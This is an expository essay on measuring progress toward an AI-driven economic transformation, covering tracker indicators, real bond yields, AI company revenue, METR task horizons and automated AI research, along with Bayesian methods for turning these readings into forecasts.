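The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* (2026) is the most systematic set of measures close to the economic transformation itself. It uses three of the six tests that Nordhaus proposed for an approaching economic singularity: faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for owners of capital, and a rising share of computers and software in the capital stock.

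The Lab left out two tests because the data are poor. Economists cannot estimate promptly and consistently how easily capital replaces labour, and nobody regularly measures the productivity growth that official statistics miss. The Lab rejected the remaining test, a rising ratio of capital to output, because the ratio could move either way. It would rise at first if firms installed machines that cannot yet automate much. Once automation was widespread, each machine would probably produce more, which would lower the ratio.

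The Lab also added output growth, labour productivity, interest rates, energy use and electricity generation. It also traces a dollar spent on a product back through the whole supply chain and measures how much of it goes to owners of capital. If a $500 phone generates $200 of wages across the supply chain and $300 of income for the owners of factories, machines and patents, capital's share is 60%. A share of 100% would mean that the product, and the machines that make it, were made without paid labour.

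The Lab rates each of its twelve indicators in five steps.

1. It arranges the series so that a rise points towards a transformation, and stretches shares near 0% and 100% with the logit formula.
2. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The model allows for persistence, meaning that an unusually high year tends to be followed by another.
3. It uses the fitted model to generate many artificial histories and fits the model again to each one, because the original trend is itself uncertain.
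4. It simulates what each series might have done after 2019 if the trend had stopped in 2010 and the series had only fluctuated around its 2010 level.
5. It compares the average of the latest year of real data with these simulations. A value in the bottom 20% is contradictory evidence. Values between the 80th and 95th percentiles are mild evidence, and anything higher is strong evidence.

The table below shows the ratings on 1 July 2026. The last column gives the number expected by chance if nothing had changed and the indicators were independent.

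| Rating | Indicators | Number | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of all business capital | 2 | 0.6 |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation | 4 | 1.8 |
| Neutral | Output growth; total factor productivity; labour productivity; energy use; capital's share along the supply chain for electronics, and for the industry where it is highest | 6 | 7.2 |
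| Contradictory | None | 0 | 2.4 |

If the twelve indicators were independent, the chance of six or more mild or strong ratings would be only 2%. But the indicators overlap. Electricity is part of energy use, software appears in two of the series, and output and labour productivity usually rise together. If the twelve were six pairs that always moved together, the chance of a result this high would be about 10%.

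Stopping the trend in 2010 also makes it easier for any series that was already rising to get a high rating. Suppose capital received 35% of income in 1997 and its share then rose by 0.2 percentage points every year. The share would be 37.6% in 2010 and 40.8% in 2026. If the simulated values spread around 37.6% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, anything above about 40.1% counts as strong evidence, so the 2026 share would qualify even though it had risen at the same rate for 29 years. The Lab chose this deliberately, because it regards the persistence of such a trend as evidence. This is a reasonable way to judge whether the economy is moving towards capital, but a poor way to judge whether AI has changed anything. The Lab describes both of its strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends.

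Building data centres may be the main cause of the mild ratings. It adds to the stock of computing equipment and the demand for electricity, and borrowing to pay for it can raise interest rates, whether or not the investment succeeds. Computing equipment has also only returned to a share it last had in the early 2000s, when no transformation followed. The Lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation at present. An undated earlier edition, *The Takeoff Tracker*, had seven neutral, three mild and two strong ratings, and only its rating for interest rates differed from the current edition.

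### What interest rates can reveal

Interest rates are the one indicator in the tracker that could move decades ahead of growth, because they depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using them to forecast AI. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. Either belief reduces the supply of savings and pushes up the real interest rate, the rate left after subtracting inflation. A standard formula for this is

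real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of death + γ × growth

where γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, a certain rise in growth from 2% to 30% would raise the interest rate by 28 percentage points.

Share prices are harder to interpret. Human extinction would make shares worthless. Fast growth would raise companies' profits, but it would also raise the interest rate at which investors discount those profits.

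Chow and his co-authors checked the link between interest rates and growth using bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real yields (the yearly return, after inflation, from holding a bond until it matures) came before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Estimating real rates from inflation forecasts for 89 countries gave similar results. However, the periods they compared overlap, and none of these countries has had anything close to 30% growth. The link also reverses in the short run, when a central bank's high rates slow the economy, so only long-term rates are useful here.

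A moderate chance of transformation would barely raise these yields. A bond's price reflects the average value of its repayment across possible futures, and that repayment is worth almost nothing in a future of extinction or unlimited abundance. If investors assign a probability p to such a future arriving before the bond matures in h years, and their other beliefs stay the same, the price falls by at most a fraction p. The yield then rises by at most −ln(1 − p) / h.

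| Chance before the bond matures | Largest rise in a 10-year yield | Largest rise in a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

Halperin drew a similarly limited conclusion from the 30-year real yield in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). On 31 March 2026 the yield was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within its historical range. He thought this showed that markets were not confidently forecasting 30% growth soon, but that a rise to 5% growth would be hard to detect. By the table's arithmetic, the yield is also consistent with a one-in-four chance of transformation within thirty years.

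Yields have risen since then. On 19 November the US Treasury auctioned ten-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.903%, up from 2.438% in July and the highest at such an auction since 2002, according to the German market report *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). *US-Anleihen* (2026) reports that four days later the 30-year real yield was 3.19% and the ten-year real yield was 2.78%, the latter about one percentage point higher than a year before. It puts the ten-year record at 4.41%, in January 2000. Investors were then financing a technology boom that raised American growth by about one percentage point for a few years.

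If the past year's rise came entirely from beliefs about AI, investors would have raised their estimated probability of a transformation within ten years by about ten percentage points, or more if they expect something less extreme than abundance or extinction. But there are other explanations. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.66% to 2.91% between 9 and 13 November, and another *US-Anleihen* report (2026) attributes this to investors expecting the Federal Reserve to raise its interest rate further. *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) connects the high real yields in major economies to bond sales by AI companies and governments. The market analyst Ed Yardeni told clients that American companies with good credit ratings had sold about $1.7 trillion of bonds by the end of July, 27% more than a year earlier, and that this was drawing money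 away from government bonds (Fortune, 2026). Heavy borrowing shows that AI companies expect high returns, but not that bond investors expect everyone to be richer.

### How bond yields react to new models

To isolate the effect of AI news, Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Simple theory predicts that yields should rise if such news makes investors expect faster growth.

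Many other events move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of the release, a result like theirs would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.039 after adjusting for the number of bonds tested). For a 30-day window, p was 0.13. A stricter test, which shifts the bond data in time and keeps the release dates fixed, gave p-values of 0.08 and 0.15, respectively. The evidence for an effect is moderate, and weaker over the longer window.

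They also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell mostly around the 17 releases after which the date moved earlier. In their simplest model, an average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year. Thirty such releases would lower it by about 1.5 points, which is most of normal growth. Investors are unlikely to have become so pessimistic while AI was improving and share prices were high.

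Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, gives another reason for doubt. He extended an earlier version of the study to 47 models, including 23 open ones that anyone could download. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about 0.1 points around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. He found that the response did not differ meaningfully with the model's quality, whether a Chinese laboratory made it, or which way the Metaculus forecast moved. If bond investors were reacting to faster progress towards general AI, at least the model's quality and the forecast's direction should probably have mattered. Investors may care more about who will profit from AI, or the release dates may coincide with unrelated market movements.

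Economists have also proposed ways for AI to lower yields while raising growth. In Caleb Maresca's model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). As Andrews and Farboodi explain the argument, the gains go to people who own risky assets such as shares, while the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer and save more. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron also dispute that lower yields mean lower expected growth. They argue that faster growth would raise tax revenue, making government debt safer and therefore more valuable to investors.

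An earlier model by the same economist implies the opposite. In Maresca (2025), households compete to accumulate wealth before AI arrives, and changing beliefs could push interest rates up well before any breakthrough. So a forecaster cannot yet say whether a small rise in yields makes a transformation more or less likely. A very large rise would be easier to interpret, particularly if the central bank was not raising its own rate. When Chow and his co-authors first made their argument, in a 2023 post, long-term real rates were low, and they concluded that either advanced AI was far off or markets were badly wrong. The models in which AI lowers yields add a third possibility, that rates may have been low even though markets correctly expected advanced AI soon.

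### What customers pay for AI

AI companies' revenue shows that customers find their products worth buying, which training costs and paper counts can't show. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July. TMTPost's third-quarter figures put computing and infrastructure costs at $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue. That implies revenue of about $17 billion for the quarter, a similar annual rate of $68 billion. OpenAI's sales were about $10 billion in the same quarter.

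Their combined revenue is roughly $108 billion a year, about a third of 1% of American GDP, although customers abroad pay part of it. If customers get two dollars of value for every dollar they spend, their net gain is also about a third of 1% of GDP. Revenue would have to be many times larger to imply a transformation, but it has been growing fast enough that this is conceivable within a few years. Halperin mentions tenfold growth at Anthropic in the previous year, but he also thinks AI companies could keep growing very quickly in a boom like that of the late 1990s, without GDP growth reaching 30%.

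Companies often report annualised revenue, which is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, and journalists often depend on unnamed sources for it. Axios reported on 29 September that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $70 billion, but its third-quarter sales imply an annual rate of about $40 billion. Both could be right only if sales jumped at the very end of the quarter or the two figures count different things. Forecasters should wait for quarterly accounts where possible. Even audited revenue measures what customers pay, not what they gain, and it would fall if competition cut prices faster than use grew.

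### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people take to do each task in a large set, mostly in software, and have AI systems attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Unlike a percentage score, the time horizon is in a unit that employers can relate to their own work, and it has no maximum.

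METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure reliably.

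This limit matters because an important threshold lies just beyond it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, recommends that governments rethink any plan based on slow progress once AI can finish software projects of several weeks by itself. Two working weeks are 80 hours, or 2.3 doublings from 16 hours.

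| Assumed doubling time | Source of the rate | Time from 16 to 80 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 7 months |
| About four months | UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, 2026 | 9 months |
| 196 days | METR, models since 2019 | 15 months |

These rates, counted from METR's test of Mythos Preview in March 2026, give dates between October 2026 and June 2027. AI may therefore already have reached the threshold without anyone being able to confirm it. Better evidence requires longer tasks, which are expensive because skilled people have to spend weeks on each one.

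An AI with a two-week horizon would still fail half the time on tasks of that length. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter and closer to what an employer needs. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that someone can grade, while real projects often involve vague requests and colleagues who change their minds. Longer horizons are good evidence of better AI, but they don't measure the later steps in the chain, where products and firms most often disappoint.

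### Automated research inside AI companies

If AI starts to speed up its own development, people outside AI companies may be among the last to know. Ajeya Cotra of METR has therefore argued for measuring what AI does inside them. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, summarises her proposals. Companies choose when to publish test scores, so a company could use a much better model internally while releasing only slightly improved ones. Cotra would like companies to report their best internal score at fixed intervals, such as every three months.

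Cotra considers productivity inside AI companies more important than scores. She would count the changes to a company's software that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed, rather than the share of code that AI writes, which AI executives like to quote. Suppose engineers spend six hours writing code for every four hours they spend reviewing it. If AI does all the writing, they still need four hours for review, so they can work at most 2.5 times as fast. If AI also does the reviewing, that limit disappears. She would also track how many higher-level decisions companies let AI make, presumably including which experiments to run.

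The published figures only partly match these proposals. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, the kind of figure that Cotra finds less useful. In September, it reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This is closer to what Cotra wants, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and nobody outside the company has checked the result.

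Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. They suggest rethinking slow forecasts if AI substantially automates more than half of that research. If Anthropic's share followed an S-shaped curve through its February and August values, it would pass 50% about two months after August. Forecasters could still disagree about whether "leading" a piece of work under supervision is the same as automating it, so the threshold is only useful if they agree beforehand on who measures it and how.

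Other evidence suggests that AI still needs a lot of human help. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. According to Help Net Security, more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and co-authors gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This test covered only two cases, but the companies' own figures lack this kind of outside check.

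Cotra prefers randomised trials, in which chance decides who may use AI for a task. Korinek cites an experiment from 2023 in which programmers with an AI assistant finished about 56% faster, but METR's first trial, in 2025, found that AI slowed experienced developers down. A later METR trial suggested a speedup, though problems with its method limit confidence in the result. Trials also take months, so their results may describe models that companies have already replaced.

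Companies have commercial reasons to keep such data private. They could send it to an outside body that publishes only an industry average, but Cotra thinks there are so few leading companies that people could guess each one's figures. A government agency could instead collect the data in confidence, as central banks do with banks. She prefers publication because researchers are still working out which indicators matter, and a small agency might not understand the data quickly enough or be able to persuade others to act on it.

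### Comparing the measures

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) groups the signs of approaching general AI into four categories: research breakthroughs, the performance of new products, use across the economy, and financial markets. He gives special attention to breakthroughs that automate research itself, and recommends using new AI products in one's own work as well as reading their scores. The number of research papers fits poorly even in the first category, because he looks for major advances and warns that the combined effect of many small ones is hard to judge.

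Comparing different categories of measures is useful because their errors have different causes. Companies can raise a model's test score by training it for the test, but that won't raise bond yields. The Federal Reserve can also raise interest rates without AI becoming able to finish longer tasks. Agreement between such measures is therefore more convincing than agreement between several that all depend on data centre spending.

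The lead times below are judgements, because nobody has yet seen an AI-driven economic transformation. "Specificity" means how rarely the measure would move in the same way if no transformation were coming.

| Measure | Likely lead time before faster growth | Specificity | Ease of distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-capability training cost | Years to decades | Low: computing has become cheaper for eighty years | Moderate: distillation and training for the test |
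| Number of AI papers | Years to decades | Very low | Easy: resubmission, career incentives and text written by AI |
| Multimodal training | Years | Low for the number of models, medium for success at physical tasks | Easy for the number of models, harder for independent robot tests |
| METR's task length | One to ten years | Medium: AI could finish long tasks that matter little to the economy | Moderate: training for similar tasks |
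| Share of AI research that AI does | Months to several years | High for faster AI progress, medium for faster growth | Easy while companies rate themselves |
| AI companies' revenue | One to ten years | Low at today's level, higher if it reaches several per cent of GDP | Moderate: annualised figures and unnamed sources |
| Long-term real interest rates | Up to decades | Low for small changes, higher for very large ones | Hard to manipulate, but central banks and borrowing also move them |
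| Computing equipment, software and electricity in the tracker | Up to a few years | Low: an investment boom has the same effect | Hard |
| Capital's share of income | Little or none | Low while it follows its old trend | Hard, though statisticians revise it |
| Growth of output and productivity | None | High if growth is very fast and lasts for years | Hard, though the figures arrive late and change |

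## Turning the readings into a probability

Readers can check the claim that falling costs make a transformation "more likely" only if it includes a probability. A forecaster can estimate that probability in six steps.

1. State the event and the deadline, here the earlier example of world growth above 20% a year for three years before 2045.
2. Choose a starting probability.
3. For each signal, write down the threshold and the date of the reading before looking at the data.
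4. Estimate how probable that reading is if the event is coming, and how probable it is if the event is not.
5. Update the starting probability.
6. Record all of these numbers with the date, so that others can score the forecast later.

The order matters because someone who already knows a reading can easily believe that a transformation would have produced it.

The second step is the least certain. One option is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in n years a chance of m / (n + m + 1) of happening in the next m years. World growth has not come near 20% a year in the 250 years or so since the Industrial Revolution began, which gives about 7% for the next 18 years. Counting from the start of farming, ten thousand years ago, gives 0.2%. The rule also leaves out everything people know about AI, and a forecaster persuaded by the models of full automation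 would start with a much higher probability. The calculation is therefore worth repeating from several starting points.

### Bayes' rule in odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

The probabilities in this example are invented.

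| Reading | Probability if the event is coming | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training costs fall past the threshold | 91% | 70% | 1.3 |
| The number of AI papers passes the threshold | 88% | 80% | 1.1 |
| Multimodal training passes the threshold | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |

A starting probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. If all three readings appear, the ratios multiply to 1.716 and the odds rise to 0.191, which is a probability of 16%.

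That multiplication assumes that the signals are independent within each of the two possible futures. They may not be. An investment boom pays for larger training runs, more researchers and more data collection, so it could push all three readings past their thresholds whether or not a transformation follows. The forecaster should then ask how much each reading adds once the earlier ones are known:

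joint ratio = ratio of the first × ratio of the second given the first × ratio of the third given the first two

If the boom explains everything, the last two ratios are 1 and the joint ratio is 1.3. The probability then rises only from 10% to 12.6%.

Suppose instead that outside auditors confirm that AI does most of the research at the leading AI companies without human direction. If the forecaster gives that a 40% chance if a transformation is coming and a 5% chance if it isn't, the ratio is 8 and the probability rises to 47%. One strong signal moves the forecast much further than three weak ones. But the result depends heavily on the 5% estimate. If the true figure is 10%, the ratio is 4 and the probability rises only to 31%.

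| Starting probability | Three signals, one shared cause (1.3) | Three independent signals (1.716) | One discriminating signal (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 12.6% | 16.0% | 47.1% |
| 30% | 35.8% | 42.4% | 77.4% |

Forecasts can also be correlated. Surveys, prediction markets and computing models have all moved towards earlier dates for general AI, which Sarma and colleagues count as a real signal. But they also warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so their errors may coincide. Optimistic forecasts can even create their own evidence by attracting investment, which then shows up in the data as higher spending. Similarly, Moore's law held partly because chipmakers treated it as a schedule they had to keep.

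### Trends that everyone expects to continue

Suppose a forecaster thinks training costs have a 95% chance of continuing to fall next year if a transformation is coming, and a 90% chance if it isn't. Another year of falling costs has a likelihood ratio of 1.06 and raises the probability of a transformation from 10% to 10.5%. If costs stop falling, which is far less likely, the ratio is 0.5 and the probability drops from 10% to 5.3%, a change more than nine times as large.

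The forecaster also knew about a long trend when choosing the starting probability. Raising the forecast each year because the trend has continued would count the same evidence twice. In the example, the likely small rise and the unlikely large drop average out to zero, so the forecaster has no reason to expect the probability to rise.

A reading can therefore be reliable and still carry little information. Sarma and colleagues rate computing trends and capital investment as highly robust signals, but the rating covers how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts a date. They also note that people on both sides of the argument about scaling expect benchmark scores to keep rising. To tell which side is right, we would need to see whether models trained at a cost of $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar tasks and long chains of reasoning.

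How far a break in a trend should move the forecast depends on its cause. If training costs stopped falling because researchers ran out of ideas, that should lower a long-range forecast more than if a trade dispute had made chips expensive. The forecaster should decide beforehand how to treat each cause, and what would count as a break in the other direction, such as a sudden tenfold fall in a series that had been falling threefold a year.

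### Finding the questions that would change a forecast

People often pick signals because the data are available. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, has tried to pick them by how much knowing the result would change a forecast. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The method could also be used for economic growth, though the results don't transfer directly.

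The researchers interviewed three superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, and 21 experts on AI or its risks. In interviews of about an hour, each person described events at successive dates that they thought at least 10% likely and that would noticeably change their estimate of the risk. The team turned these into 75 questions with exact criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the team chose 13 for a longer survey, based partly on their answers. Participants in that survey estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if that event happened.

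The score for a question is the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer should remove on average. The uncertainty of a probability p is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

and the score is

1 − (average H after learning the answer) / (H before)

In the invented growth example, the training-cost reading would remove about 4% of the uncertainty, and the auditors' finding would remove about 14%. If the auditors' finding were a hundred times less likely in both futures, its ratio would still be 8, but it would remove only about 0.1% because it would almost never appear. Questions therefore score higher when their answers are both uncertain and important.

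| Question | Uncertainty removed, superforecasters | Uncertainty removed, experts |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI unintentionally kill over a million people by 2050, with a weak response? | 6.34% | not asked |
| Do AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money by 2030? | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Does revenue from deep learning, the method behind current AI, double every two years until 2030? | 1.68% | 0.64% |
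| Does a computer pass a well-known version of the Turing test by 2030? | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Do machines match human intelligence before 2040? | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The last two questions came from public forecasting websites. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions from such websites (p = 0.025). This is partly because people use those websites to forecast events that interest them rather than to find indicators of something else.

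Revenue is the most useful of these results for an economic forecast. The superforecasters gave revenue a 33% chance of doubling that fast, and on average thought extinction would be 2.5 times as likely if it did. They presumably saw revenue as evidence of how powerful and widely used AI had become, which would matter at least as much for growth as for extinction risk.

The scores are fragile. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 17%, and no difference between individual questions was statistically significant. The second question in the table scored high because of one superforecaster, who thought the event only 0.5% likely but would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

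The study also shows that multiplying the effects of overlapping signals can give badly wrong results. Seven superforecasters considered every combination of four leading questions. They estimated that all four events together would make the risk about 11 times as high. Multiplying the events' separate average effects gives a factor of about 1,400, which would push their starting risk of 0.94% far above 100%. Extreme individual answers explain some of that gap, but the events also overlap, since an AI that seeks power is more likely to kill people. Estimating the effect of a combination directly is therefore safer.

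To apply the method to growth, an interviewer would ask economists as well as AI researchers what they would expect to see by 2030 if 20% growth were coming. The questions can then go online, as FRI's did in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). There, anyone can forecast an indicator and the final outcome given that indicator.

### How forecasters have done

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

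Panels of forecasters have been bad at predicting AI benchmark results. In FRI's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average chance of 2.3% that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Forecasts at those averages would get Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. FRI's 2025 review, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that both groups had also underestimated progress on other AI tests.

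*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors, made the opposite error. It described AI automating its own development within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, two years of predicted progress take about three. The grading was a self-assessment, but the result was not flattering. According to Sarma and colleagues, Kokotajlo had moved his estimate for general AI from around 2027 to around 2030 by late 2025.

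Nobody can yet check the accuracy of forecasts of general AI itself, and the history of such forecasts is discouraging. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of when it would arrive, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from those that had already failed. Between successive rounds of a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. The wording of the question alone can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

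Some growth forecasts are now old enough to check. In 2013, Byrne and colleagues projected that American labour productivity would grow by about 1.75% a year, and described an even faster recovery as a reasonable prospect, partly because computer chips were improving rapidly. Productivity grew by a little over 1% a year from then until 2019. This is only one forecast, but anyone watching training costs could make the same mistake of expecting rapid technical progress to show up in productivity.

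Panels underestimated benchmarks, but that doesn't justify raising every AI forecast. People who predict test scores well may still predict economic growth badly, and the errors have run in opposite directions.

### Why growth forecasts differ

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent survey of growth forecasts. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists' median forecast for American growth was 2.5% a year for both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. Eight of nine government and private forecasts for 2025–2029 were between 1.9% and 2.1%.

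The researchers also asked what would happen if AI progressed rapidly. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work by 2030, and does the work as cheaply and reliably as they do. Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%.

| Group | Growth in 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
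| General public | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |
| AI specialists | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

No group's median growth forecast came close to 20%, even with AI that could do most work, though some individual AI specialists forecast growth well above 10%.

Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among experts about the long run came from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Tom Cunningham had instead argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI and the economy mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become.

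Economists who expected little change pointed to the long delays before electricity and computers affected the economy, to an ageing population and lower immigration, and to the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, the respondents with the highest forecasts for 2030 expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these factors. Some also doubted that American GDP would still be a meaningful measure if that happened.

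Economic models differ even more. Karger and colleagues cite a projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI will make American GDP 1.5% larger by 2035 and 3.7% larger by 2075. In a model by Korinek, productivity grows by more than 18% a year once AI can replace workers generally. Three months of growth at that rate would exceed the total gain that the Penn Wharton model projects by 2075. As in the models described earlier, most of the gap comes from assumptions about how fully machines can replace people and whether AI speeds up invention.

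These assumptions limit how much an early signal can change a forecast. Training costs, papers and multimodal training are evidence about what AI will be able to do. Suppose a forecaster gives a transformation a 1% chance if AI progress is slow, 3% if it is moderate and 20% if it is rapid. With the economists' average chances for the three scenarios (39% slow, 47% moderate and 14% rapid), the overall probability is 4.6%. A signal that doubled the chance of rapid progress, and lowered the other two in proportion, would raise the overall probability to 7.1%. If the forecaster were certain that progress would be rapid, it would be 20%. To go above 20%, the forecaster would need evidence about how the economy will respond, such as firms reorganising quickly around AI or AI shortening physical experiments.

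The survey is a limited guide to expert opinion. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted completed it, and it took them eight hours on average. The economists who took part were also younger and less cited than those invited, although adjusting for experience and location made little difference. The answers predate the models released later in 2026. The survey's great advantage is that its forecasts are exact, so researchers can score the first set once figures for 2029 are available.

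### Should a threshold trigger action?

A forecaster who has written down thresholds can also commit to a response when a reading crosses one. Sarma and colleagues' April 2026 review contains arguments for and against doing so.

In favour, they recommend concrete triggers for revisiting plans, partly because planners tend to settle on comfortable futures. They would match each trigger to the decision. Security measures should respond to what a model can demonstrably do, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can respond to job losses and wages, but governments need years to set up such programmes, so they would have to start before the losses appeared.

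They argue against automatic triggers by pointing out that AI has already passed professional examinations and exhausted tests meant to last for years, and that no single achievement led to a dramatic change in policy. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, people argue about what crossing it means, and the best response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. A threshold can also become obsolete quickly. The review listed FrontierMath as a mathematics test on which models remained well below experts. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest part of the test.

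The objections to automatic policies are convincing, but they are much weaker against automatic reviews. A government could commit to publishing a new assessment within sixty days of a reading crossing its threshold, without deciding in advance how to respond. Officials could not then quietly ignore the reading or raise the threshold, and a badly chosen threshold would lead only to an unnecessary review.

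Whether to act also depends on what is at stake. If preparing costs C and would avoid a loss of L should the transformation come, preparing is worthwhile when

probability > C / L

If preparation costs $14 billion and would avoid a loss of $100 billion, the break-even probability is 14%. In the invented example, three independent signals raise the probability from 10% to 16%, which is enough to justify preparing, but three signals of one investment boom raise it only to 12.6%. If preparation cost $5 billion, it would be worthwhile even at the starting 10%, so more precise readings would not change the decision.

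The loss is usually the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Sarma and colleagues warn that a large enough imagined catastrophe can justify almost any spending, while the harms of acting too early, such as research that never happens, are hard to count. The forecaster should therefore also write down C and L before looking at the readings, because it is easy to adjust them afterwards to suit a decision already made.
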